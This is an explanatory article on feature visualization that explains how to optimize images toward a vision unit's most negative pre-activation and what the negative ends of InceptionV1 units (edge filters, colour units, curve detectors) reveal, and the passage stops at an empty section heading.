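# Minimizing activations and reading the negative end of vision units

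## Units, pre-activations and optimized images

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and has a computer construct an image that drives this part to an extreme value, usually the highest it can reach. If the image is full of curves, the part probably detects curves. Neuroscientists used a similar idea in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) treats the computer method as a continuation of this search for preferred stimuli, except that the computer can synthesize the stimulus from scratch.

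Nearly all work on optimized images tries to increase activation. A smaller body of work constructs images that drive the value of part of a network as far below zero as possible. Whether this is sensible depends on how the network handles negative values, because many vision networks compute them and then discard them.

### The weighted sum and the ReLU

A convolutional network processes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. To compute a single number, a layer takes a small window of the previous layer's output, multiplies every value in the window by a learned weight, and adds up the products together with one more learned number, the bias:

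z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies a nonlinearity. The most common one is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

a = max(z, 0)

Prince (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, calls z the pre-activation and a the activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0 give a pre-activation of 2.5, which passes through unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −0.5, and inputs of 1 and 2 give −3.5. Both of these produce an output of zero, so the next layer receives the same value in either case.

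*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a positive weight as excitation and a negative weight as inhibition. Its example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Earlier detectors for curves of a similar orientation excite a curve detector, and those for curves of the opposing orientation inhibit it.

Every convolution in InceptionV1 ends in a ReLU. From the second convolution onward, then, the inputs x are never negative, and this has a useful consequence. When all the inputs are zero, z equals the bias. The pre-activation can fall below the bias only if some input with a negative weight is active. So a strongly negative value usually tells a researcher more than that the preferred pattern is missing: something in the image is actively pushing the value down. (A large negative bias could do it alone, but the bias is the same for every image and cannot explain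 why one image gives a lower value than another.)

### Channels, receptive fields and directions

A layer slides a window across its input grid and applies the same weights at every position, so each set of weights produces a map of values called a channel. A unit is either a whole channel or a channel at one position, and many authors use "neuron" for either. For example, one middle layer of InceptionV1 has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so each channel has 196 values per image.

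The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from two properties of each layer, the width k of the window and the stride s, which is the number of positions the window moves at each step:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

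The sum runs over all layers up to the unit. For InceptionV1, the formula gives 7 pixels after the first convolution, up to 91 at the stage called mixed3b, and up to 363 at mixed4d. The input image is only 224 pixels wide, so a unit in the later layers can in principle depend on any pixel. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre of the receptive field in a roughly Gaussian shape, and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

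Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A direction's activation is the dot product of the layer's values with the weights, or the sum of each unit's value times its weight. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Because weights can be negative, a direction's activation can be negative even after every unit in the layer has passed through a ReLU. The negative end of a direction therefore differs somewhat from the negative end of a unit. The ReLU sets a unit's negative values to zero before the next layer receives them, but the units that produce a direction's negative activation may all be positive, and the next layer can still use their values.

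Single units may still be meaningful, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. This makes features (properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear) more likely to line up with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. Consistent with this, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reported that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than individual units did.

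Units are far from perfectly aligned with features. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. They call such units polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. The features' directions overlap, so one active feature registers as slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models and warn that polysemantic units alone do not prove it.

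### How feature visualization works

The simplest way to read a unit is to run a large collection of real images through the network and pick out some, called dataset examples, by the activation they produce. Researchers often look at the nine images with the highest activation. Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of this practice. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The top nine may also show only one of several kinds of image that excite the unit, and the collection may lack the images that would be most informative.

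Synthesizing an image avoids the first problem because the procedure adds only what changes the activation. The researcher freezes the network's weights and adjusts the image x to make the activation a(x) as high as possible. The basic method has three steps.

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, meaning how much the activation would rise or fall for a small change in each pixel.
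3. Move every pixel a small distance along the gradient, and repeat from step 2:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε × ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. The ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so if the starting noise makes the pre-activation negative, the researcher has to follow the gradient of the pre-activation rather than that of the ReLU output. The researcher must also choose whether to optimize the unit at one position or the whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly optimized the whole channel.

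On its own, this recipe does not work very well. It produces fine, high-frequency patterns that the network responds to strongly but a person cannot recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, optimized for the class "bell pepper" in a classifier called CaffeNet. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like static. Nobody fully understands what causes these patterns, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute them partly to layers with a stride above 1 and to pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. Both kinds of layer leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

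Most of the effort in feature visualization therefore goes into restraining this noise. The direct approach is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the objective, for example one that grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels. Such a penalty also suppresses real edges, because they too are differences between neighbouring pixels. At the other extreme, a researcher can search only among images that a separate generator network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it is hard to know which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator.

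The 2017 recipe of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert falls between the two and became a standard. The first of its two main ingredients is a change in how the computer stores the image. The optimizer adjusts the coefficients of a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, rather than adjusting pixels. The recipe also rescales the frequencies to have equal energy and transforms the colours to remove the correlations between them. The best possible images stay the same, but the optimizer takes a different route and settles into different local optima. The three were unsure whether this parameterization only speeds up the search or also acts as a restraint.

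The second ingredient is a set of small random transformations before each step. A fragile pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel sits in exactly the right place will lose its effect after a slight shift or rotation, so the optimizer gains little by building it. The settings were as follows:

- 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05
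- padding of 16 pixels around the image, to avoid artifacts at the edges
- a random shift ("jitter") of up to 16 pixels
- scaling by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotation by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- a second jitter of up to 8 pixels, after which the padding comes off

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) still uses a default jitter of 16 pixels and then 8, but it uses no jitter in some early blocks of the network and only 4 pixels in some of the next ones. With strong jitter, the finished image did not reliably excite the unit at the centre. The paper uses less jitter in these blocks to get more accurate activation values, although the resulting images are harder to interpret. A feature visualization therefore depends partly on its settings, and two images of the same unit are comparable only if the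 settings match.

Even a well-made image can give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, a single run by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon of about the right texture and colour. An image that strongly activates one unit may also strongly activate others. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the class "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

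### InceptionV1 and CLIP

Much of the evidence on both ends of a unit comes from two families of networks. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier that won that year's ImageNet competition. The team trained it on about 1.2 million photographs to choose among 1,000 classes. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven networks over many crops of each image, and the right class was missing from its top five predictions in 6.67% of cases. For one network with one crop, the figure was 10.07%. The network is 22 layers deep and consists largely of nine modules, which are named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs convolutions with windows of different widths side by side and stacks their channels together. The network is very small by current standards, so people can go through it unit by unit. ImageNet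 includes over a hundred breeds of dog, so many of the units they find are for snouts, fur and floppy ears.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes training two networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pulls the vectors of each image and its own text together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The image networks were three Vision Transformers and five ResNets, which are convolutional networks whose blocks each add their input to their output. The ResNets range from RN50 to RN50x64, where the suffix gives the approximate multiple of RN50's compute. In these ResNets, the pre-activation at the end of a block is the sum of the block's input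 and its convolutions' output, just before the final ReLU. Because captions can mention anything, training could lead CLIP's units to represent a much wider range of concepts than the ImageNet classes cover.

For either network, a search through a dataset can find images at every level of activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert observed that optimization generally yields one extremely positive example and, if the researcher reverses the objective, a very negative one. It is unclear from these examples whether the images at the negative end show a concept in its own right, perhaps the opposite of the one at the positive end, or only a jumble of whatever happens to have negative weights. It is also unclear whether the image at the positive extreme represents how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, nearly all of which activate it far less.

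## How to optimize an image for a strongly negative response

To make a negative visualization, a researcher runs ordinary feature visualization with the sign of the objective reversed. The optimizer moves each pixel against the gradient of the activation rather than along it:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε × ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Minimizing a unit's activation a(x) over images x is the same as maximizing −a(x), and this also works for directions. If h holds a layer's values at one position and v holds a direction's weights, then −(h·v) = h·(−v), so the image that gives v its lowest value also gives the opposite direction its highest. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes minimization this way and illustrates it with unit 484 of layer mixed4d in InceptionV1.

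The Fourier parameterization and the random transformations stay the same. If the objective includes a penalty, only the activation term changes sign, so a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, becomes −a(x) − λR(x). Negating the whole expression would turn the penalty into a reward, and the optimizer would fill the image with the noise that R is supposed to suppress.

### Below zero the ReLU has no gradient

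The objective must use the unit's value before the ReLU. For example, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of −0.2 has the pre-ReLU value z = x₁ − x₂ − 0.2.

| Input | Pre-activation z | ReLU output a | Gradient of z | Gradient of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | −1.2 | 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The gradient of z is the same everywhere. The gradient of a, the ReLU's output, matches it while z is positive but is zero once z is negative, because small changes to the image then leave a at zero.

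Suppose the optimizer starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1. Each step lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which reduces z by 0.2. After four steps the input is (0.6, 0.4) and z is 0. An optimizer that minimizes the ReLU output stops here, while one that minimizes z continues for six more steps to (0, 1), where both inputs reach the ends of their allowed range. The two results would lead to quite different readings of the unit, because (0.6, 0.4) still has more of what excites the unit than of what inhibits it, and only (0, 1) shows the inhibiting pattern on its own.

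Code for ordinary maximization often reads the pre-activation too. One example is a copy of DeepDream, an early program for exaggerating the patterns a network detects, which solaris33 (2017) posted online. The flat region is a bigger problem for minimization, which pushes the unit into it. In maximization it mostly causes trouble at the start, where a different noise image may avoid it by beginning above zero.

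Using the pre-activation removes only the last ReLU on the path, so ReLUs in earlier layers still block gradients wherever their units are off. If an earlier unit could inhibit the target but is off everywhere in the starting image, no gradient passes through it, and the optimizer can switch it on only as a side effect of other changes. A negative visualization may therefore miss a strong inhibitor, though starting from a different image may reveal it. Maximizing the target can miss excitatory inputs for the same reason.

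A related problem arises at the output of a classifier. The network computes a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. *Feature Visualization* notes that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the other classes less likely. Conversely, an image can lower the probability of a class by making another class more likely, so almost any clear picture of a cat will lower the probability of "bell pepper". Minimizing the logit instead favors evidence against bell peppers in particular. Logits have no ReLU after them, so negative values are not set to zero.

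For a hidden unit, though, the ReLU discards the size of a negative value, so most of what the optimizer achieves has no effect on the network's output for that image. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this as a problem with the results of minimization, which it calls most inhibiting images. The problem limits what minimization can establish, but the method is still useful because the image can reveal which patterns inhibit the unit. Those patterns matter whenever something else in a picture excites the unit.

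### The objective in code

Lucid, an open-source library for visualizing neural networks, lets the user choose the layer before or after the ReLU. Its tutorial reads from mixed4a_pre_relu, and it treats objectives as things that the user can add together. The library also has a notebook named negative_neurons, to which *Learned Features* links. The notebook reproduces the negative channel images in *Feature Visualization*, so it minimizes whole channels rather than single positions. The article's example is unit 492 of mixed4a. In Lucid's notation, an objective for the negative end of that channel takes one line:

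`obj = -1 * objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 492)`

Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, supports the same kind of arithmetic on objectives and runs for 512 steps by default. Its optimizer minimizes the objective, so its built-in channel objective is the negative of the channel's mean activation. To optimize for the negative end, a user can multiply that objective by −1 or write a new one without the usual minus sign.

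### One position or the whole channel

Averaging over a channel has a drawback that is specific to pre-activations, because positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose the unit from the table slides along a row of eleven pixels, so that it has ten positions. At each position it subtracts the pixel on the right from the pixel on the left, and then subtracts 0.2. In the average, every pixel except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

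mean z = (x₁ − x₁₁)/10 − 0.2

The lowest possible mean is −0.3. Any row that starts with a black pixel (0) and ends with a white one (1) achieves it, whatever the nine pixels in between. Minimizing z at a single position instead gives −1.2, which only a black pixel followed by a white one achieves.

The same cancellation occurs in larger networks. When a convolution moves one position at a time, the mean of its pre-activations depends only on the average value of each input channel, apart from border effects, so the arrangement of the weights within the window has no effect. Arrangements that earlier layers detect still affect the mean, so the problem is worst for units near the input, such as edge detectors. Using the mean of the ReLU outputs would preserve the effect of the arrangement but bring back the vanishing gradient.

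Optimizing a single position avoids this, but the image then contains only one copy of the pattern, and the objective doesn't depend on anything outside the unit's receptive field. Lucent uses the centre position by default. If the grid has an even width and height, like the 14 by 14 grids in the middle of InceptionV1, it uses the lower right of the four central positions.

### Dot product and cosine similarity

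For a direction there is a further choice. The dot product h·v can become large because h points the same way as v, or simply because h is very long. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which maps the combinations of units that are active together in InceptionV1, therefore multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

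C = (h·v)ᵖ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ᵖ = (h·v) × cosᵖ

Let v be (1, 0) and p be 4. The vector h = (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with v and a cosine of 0.6, so C is 3 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.39. The vector (2, 0) has a dot product of only 2, but its cosine is 1, so C is 2. C is therefore higher for (2, 0), even though the dot product is higher for (3, 4), whose larger component is perpendicular to v.

The power p should be even when negative values are involved. The vector (−2, 0) points directly away from v and has a cosine of −1. With p = 4, the factor cosᵖ is 1 and C is −2, which has the correct sign. With p = 3, the factor is −1 and C is +2, the same score as for (2, 0), which points along v. An optimizer maximizing C could then find a vector that points away from v. Reversing v flips the sign of C when p is even, so minimizing C is the same as maximizing it for −v, but reversing v leaves C unchanged when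 p is odd.

Lucid's *Simple Activation Atlas* notebook uses p = 4 but replaces the cosine term with 0.1 wherever it would be lower. This keeps some gradient alive when h and v are nearly at right angles, where a high power of the cosine is almost flat. It also means that a minus sign in front of the objective is no longer equivalent to reversing v. On the negative side the cosine term stays fixed at 0.1, so the objective becomes the dot product times 0.0001 and takes no account of the angle. To keep the emphasis on angle at the negative end, the user has to reverse v itself. (The notebook divides by the length of h but not by that of v, and it averages the products instead of summing them, so its "cosine" is only proportional to the real one.)

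In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used this objective, without the floor, to test which combinations of values an image can produce in two InceptionV1 units. They treated the two values as a point in a plane and set 60 target angles around the full circle, so in three of the four quadrants the target for at least one unit was negative. In the layer conv2d2, the pair whose responses to ImageNet photographs were most strongly anti-correlated responded to gratings of opposite orientation. The optimizer reached the other quadrants but had difficulty making both units positive, the only combination that the next ReLU leaves unchanged. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that the network learned to prevent this combination. The optimizer had no such difficulty with other anti-correlated pairs, so two units that rarely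 fire together on photographs are not necessarily opposites.

### What counts as negative

The dataset mean is a better reference than zero for judging whether a unit's response to an image is unusual. Zero is a natural reference point for a unit before a ReLU, because the next layer receives nothing when the value is below it, but the unit's usual value may be far from zero. If a unit has a mean pre-activation of −1.5 over a dataset and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of −1 is negative but one standard deviation above average. A value of 0.5 is positive but unusually low for a unit with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Measuring distance from the mean in standard deviations also makes it possible to compare units with different ranges. Hamblin and colleagues instead divided each unit's values by the highest value that unconstrained optimization reached.

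With a plain objective, subtracting a constant from a(x) doesn't affect the image because the gradient stays the same, and dividing by a constant only changes the step size. Adding the cosine term makes the image depend on the reference point, because moving the origin changes the angle between h and v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6. Subtracting a dataset mean of (3, 3) from h gives (0, 1), and the cosine becomes 0.

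Lucid's notebook measures angles from the origin. It also applies whitening, which compensates for activations varying much more along some directions than others. It multiplies the direction v by the inverse of a matrix holding the average product of every pair of units, without subtracting their means. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening can improve the images, and that the reason for the improvement is not fully understood. Whitening can also give v negative weights where it had none. This matters when minimizing the response in a layer whose values have already passed through a ReLU, because a direction with no negative weights cannot go below zero there.

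### Several starts

The optimizer settles into a local optimum, so you can't tell from one run whether an image produces the most negative response possible. Hamblin and colleagues optimized for each target angle from five noise images and plotted the best result. The image-drawing function in Lucid's notebook makes two attempts by default and keeps the higher-scoring one for each direction.

A researcher who wants only the lowest value can keep just the best run, but this hides the other patterns if several unrelated ones inhibit the unit. The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* can help find them. For each image in a batch, it multiplies the responses of every pair of channels and sums the products over all positions, which gives a table of the textures that occur together. It then penalizes images whose tables are similar. *Feature Visualization* warns that this term can add unrelated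 details, such as eyes. An eye in one of several negative images is therefore weak evidence that eyes inhibit the unit, unless it also appears without the diversity term.

### Smooth nonlinearities

Many newer networks, including most Vision Transformers, replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU shrinks small negative values without removing them, turning −0.5 into about −0.15. Its lowest output is about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75. As z decreases further, the output rises back towards zero, reaching −0.004 at z = −3.

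With GELU, the gradient no longer vanishes just below zero, but minimizing the output still fails to find the most negative pre-activation. At the input (0, 1) in the earlier example, z is −1.2 and GELU gives about −0.14. An optimizer minimizing this output will raise z towards −0.75. The researcher should still minimize z, but the next layer receives a larger signal from a mildly negative unit than from a very negative one.

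*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) found that negative pre-activations play an active role in a small group of language-model neurons that distinguish similar inputs. This result does not automatically transfer to vision networks, and certainly not to those with ReLUs.

### Starting from a real photograph

The procedures so far all build an image from noise. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) instead edits a real photograph to raise or lower a unit's activation, and uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to keep the result realistic. A diffusion model turns noise into an image over many steps. If the sampler adds no randomness along the way, the final image is a fixed, differentiable function of the initial noise and the text inputs. Backpropagation through all the steps can therefore give the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to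 those inputs.

The edit starts by finding noise and text inputs from which Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the photograph. The optimizer then adjusts them to maximize

±a(x) − d(x, x₀)

with a plus to raise the unit and a minus to lower it. The term d penalizes differences from the original photograph x₀, but only within the outline of the main object. The background is free to change.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to units of a ResNet50 classifier that earlier work had labelled as spurious, meaning that they respond to something other than the object in the class. For a unit linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for a unit linked to "prairie chicken". The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly, which is good evidence that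 it relies on the background. An earlier method without the diffusion model reached higher activations, but its images were less useful here because they mostly showed artificial patterns and tended to reduce confidence in the class.

The method uses units in the last layer before the classification. In a standard ResNet50, each of these values is an average of ReLU outputs, so it cannot fall below zero. Once the unit is off at every position, the objective cannot improve further. The sand-free photograph therefore shows what removes the sand feature, not the opposite of sand, which would be whatever drives the pre-activation furthest below zero.

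In the two-input unit, removing the exciting input from (1, 0) gives (0, 0), with a pre-activation of −0.2. Adding the inhibiting input as well gives (0, 1), with a pre-activation of −1.2. The ReLU output is zero in both cases, so only the pre-activation distinguishes them. To look for images that contain an inhibiting pattern in a real network, a researcher could keep the diffusion model and minimize the average pre-activation instead, but this would miss any pattern that Stable Diffusion does not readily generate. The researcher could then compare the pre-activations of the two edited photographs. If the strongly negative image scores only slightly lower than the one with the sand removed, it probably shows little more than the absence of sand.

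## What the negative end shows in InceptionV1

In conv2d0, the first convolution of InceptionV1, a unit's most negative image is its most positive image with the colours reversed, so you can work it out without running an optimizer. This stops being true in the next layer, and the deeper the unit, the harder it is to relate what inhibits it to what excites it.

### Colour reversal in the first convolution

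A conv2d0 unit sees a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 147 numbers, and the pre-activation is z(x) = w·x + b. No ReLU comes before it. Write the patch as a uniform mid-grey m plus a deviation d. Reversing the colours turns m + d into m − d, so

z(m + d) = z(m) + w·d

z(m − d) = z(m) − w·d

The reversed patch gives a value as far from the response to grey as the original does, but on the other side. If pixel values can go equally far above and below m, every patch has a valid reversal. The reversal of the highest-scoring patch is then the lowest-scoring patch, because if another patch scored lower, its reversal would score above the maximum.

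For example, a single-pixel filter might have weights of −1, −1 and 2 on red, green and blue, and a bias of 0.1. With colour values between 0 and 1, its output is 0.1 for mid-grey, 2.1 for pure blue (0, 0, 1), and −1.9 for yellow, the reversal of blue. For an edge detector, the reversal swaps the dark side and the light side.

With real photographs the reversal is only approximate. A dataset rarely contains both a photograph and its colour negative, and the filter constrains only one weighted sum of the 147 numbers, so the two extreme patches can differ in many other ways. For stripes of equal width, the reversal is the same pattern shifted by one stripe. Since a channel applies its filter at every position, a single photograph of stripes can contain both the highest and the lowest value of a stripe-detecting channel, a few pixels apart. Whole photographs from the two ends may then look alike,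 and only the cropped patches show the difference.

The derivation works for any weights, including random ones. Colour reversal at the two ends of a conv2d0 unit is therefore no evidence that training produced an opposition. Better evidence comes from the way the filters pair up. Most conv2d0 units are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one orientation. As Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, point out, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, both in InceptionV1 and in other vision models. If the first filter of a pair has the value z, the second has −z, ignoring the biases. The ReLU discards the negative value, but the other filter passes the same information on as a positive one. Some units in the next layer, conv2d1, add the two together:

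max(z, 0) + max(−z, 0) = |z|

A "complex Gabor" unit fires for an edge whichever side is dark. So the network uses both ends of this axis, though this requires two units.

A more recent network shows similar pairs. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) trained a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with channels arranged in on-off pairs. The paper shows two units from the second convolution, each with the eight test images that most activate its "on" channel and the eight for its "off" channel. The paired channels learned opposite kernels, and respond to reversed edges or to regions with the opposite colour or contrast. This is weaker evidence than the pairs in InceptionV1, because the architecture paired the channels in advance and the paper shows only two examples.

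### From colour to orientation

The derivation fails after the first ReLU. A complex Gabor unit responds equally to an edge and its colour reversal, so some other input must drive it negative. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors in conv2d1. So for these units, the opposite of a vertical edge is a horizontal line, regardless of which side of the edge is dark.

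Colour units change in a similar way. Up to conv2d2, colour-contrast detectors respond to a transition between nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a onward, many colour units compare a colour with the absence of colour. One black-and-white detector in mixed3a has almost no large positive weights. Its inputs are colour detectors, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* summarizes it as roughly NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

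Any strong colour should push this unit below zero. Its two ends form a meaningful axis from grey to colourful, but the negative end is more varied. An image can be colourful in many ways, so one negative visualization might show red and another green. The positive end shows the absence of colour, and a researcher who looked only at the most activating images could easily mistake the unit for a detector of whatever the grey photographs contained.

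### Curve detectors

The best evidence for a meaningful negative end in InceptionV1 comes from the curve detectors in mixed3b, ten units that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Cammarata and colleagues studied unit 379 most closely. Its average pre-activation across the dataset is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases.

In a sample of image crops spanning many levels of a curve-detecting unit's activation, the crops with the highest values contained curves like the one in the unit's feature visualization. Weakly positive crops contained curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Near zero, most crops had straight lines or no arcs, although some had curves about 45 degrees away from the orientation that excites the unit. The most negative crops contained curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

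A curve with the wrong orientation gives the unit a lower value than a straight line does. If negative values reflected only the absence of the right curve, crops without any curve would have the lowest values. The unit's value therefore depends on curves at both the positive and negative ends.

Cammarata also labelled over 800 crops by hand without looking at their activations. The sample had a fixed number of crops from each activation range of width 100, so the rare extremes were well represented. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve, and they separated cleanly by activation. Cammarata was the only labeller, had helped develop the hypothesis, and labelled crops for only one unit, but attribution to earlier units also traced the responses to the curves themselves.

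But "opposing" is a broad label. A curve can face any direction in a full circle, so an arch and a bowl are 180 degrees apart. Orientations within 45 degrees of the best one cover a quarter of the circle, so a randomly oriented curve has a 75% chance of being "opposing". The negative end of unit 379 is better described as "a curve that faces another way" than as one specific opposite curve.

A curve facing the exact opposite way excites some of the earlier curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues measured how the curve units respond as the orientation of a curve changes. In mixed3b, each unit's response forms a single, roughly Gaussian bump around its best orientation, and where one unit stops firing another starts. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a have a second, weaker bump 180 degrees away, which they call an echo. This is probably because an arch and a bowl are both horizontal at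 their midpoints, so a detector that combines short edges will partly match either. A linear filter automatically responds in opposite ways to a pattern and its colour reversal, but the network takes several layers to separate a curve from its opposite.

Single images are weaker evidence than these patterns. When Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves, the best ones activated curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. An optimizer can exploit such details when maximizing or minimizing, so I would trust the hundreds of labelled crops over any one negative visualization of a curve detector.

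The curve at the negative end of one detector usually excites another, so the network again represents both ends with positive activations. "Double curve" detectors, which respond to two orientations at once, help fill the gaps that the ten units leave in the circle of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, and found more curve detectors that can't be seen by looking at single units. So even if no unit seems to fire for the curve that inhibits unit 379, the layer may still represent that curve along a direction.

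### Buildings, wheels and eyes

The evidence is much more limited from mixed4a onward. *Feature Visualization* shows unit 492 of mixed4a in six panels. Two contain optimized images, one for each end, and the other four contain dataset examples with minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum activation. The panel labels give the activation level but don't name a concept at either end.

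Elsewhere the article compares the unit's dataset examples with its optimized image, in a figure captioned with the question of whether the unit detects buildings or sky. So the positive end alone has two plausible readings, which would lead to different guesses about the opposite. The display is a good demonstration of how to look at a unit, but it is not evidence that unit 492 has opposed concepts at its two ends.

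*Learned Features* reports that wheels activate unit 484 of mixed4d most, and that the image optimized for the unit's negative end shows something that seems to have eyes. It concludes that positive and negative activations are "unrelated", although it also says that negative activations seem to be linked to concepts.

Calling wheels and eyes "unrelated" may be too strong, since both are round with a distinct centre. A wheel detector that also fired for eyes would make many mistakes on a dataset full of animals, so training could have given the unit negative weights from eye detectors. This is speculation, and one pair of images is not enough to settle it. A direct test would be to paste eyes into photographs of wheels and compare the drop in the unit's value with the drop from pasting in other round objects.

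Later layers are hard to read even at the positive end. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that in mixed4d units begin to react to several unrelated concepts, and that most images in mixed5b are "nonsensical collages". An unreadable negative image from mixed5b is weak evidence that the unit has no concept at its negative end, because the unit's positive image may be just as unreadable.

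### Can people guess the least activating image?

In an appendix to a 2024 paper on inhibition, Hamblin and colleagues report testing this on 48 people. They used 15 directions from each of three layers, conv2d0, mixed4a and mixed5a. For each direction, participants saw six example images from the positive end and then nine new images, which included another most activating image, a least activating image and seven distractors. A random guess would pick a particular image about one time in nine.

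Participants could find the new most activating image in all three layers. They found the least activating image significantly more often in conv2d0 than in the two later layers (p ≈ 0.00001). This is expected because the filters in conv2d0 are linear, so a participant can look for the photograph with the reversed colours or edges, while no such rule works in mixed4a or mixed5a.

So people cannot reliably infer a late direction's negative end from its positive end, as they can for an early one. The p-value is for the difference between layers, and it doesn't measure how large that difference was or show that people were only guessing in the later layers. For several reasons, the late directions may still have something coherent at their negative ends.

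The choice of directions favoured the positive end. Hamblin and colleagues found them with k-means, a method they took from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023). K-means sorts a layer's activation vectors into clusters of similar ones, and the centre of each cluster serves as a direction. The images at the direction's positive end should therefore be similar, but the procedure doesn't look for a second cluster on the opposite side. If the clustering used values from after the ReLU, a cluster centre also has no negative weights, so the direction's value can't fall below zero, and its least activating images show only that the relevant units are off.

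The images were also real photographs, which contain much more than the pattern that lowers the activation. An optimized image might have isolated that pattern, but it might also have been harder to recognize.

The task measured whether people can predict one end from the other. A different experiment could show participants six of a unit's least activating images and ask them to find a seventh. If they succeeded, the negative end would be coherent even though people could not predict it from the positive end. Wheels and eyes might well be such a case.

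### Related classes in newer networks

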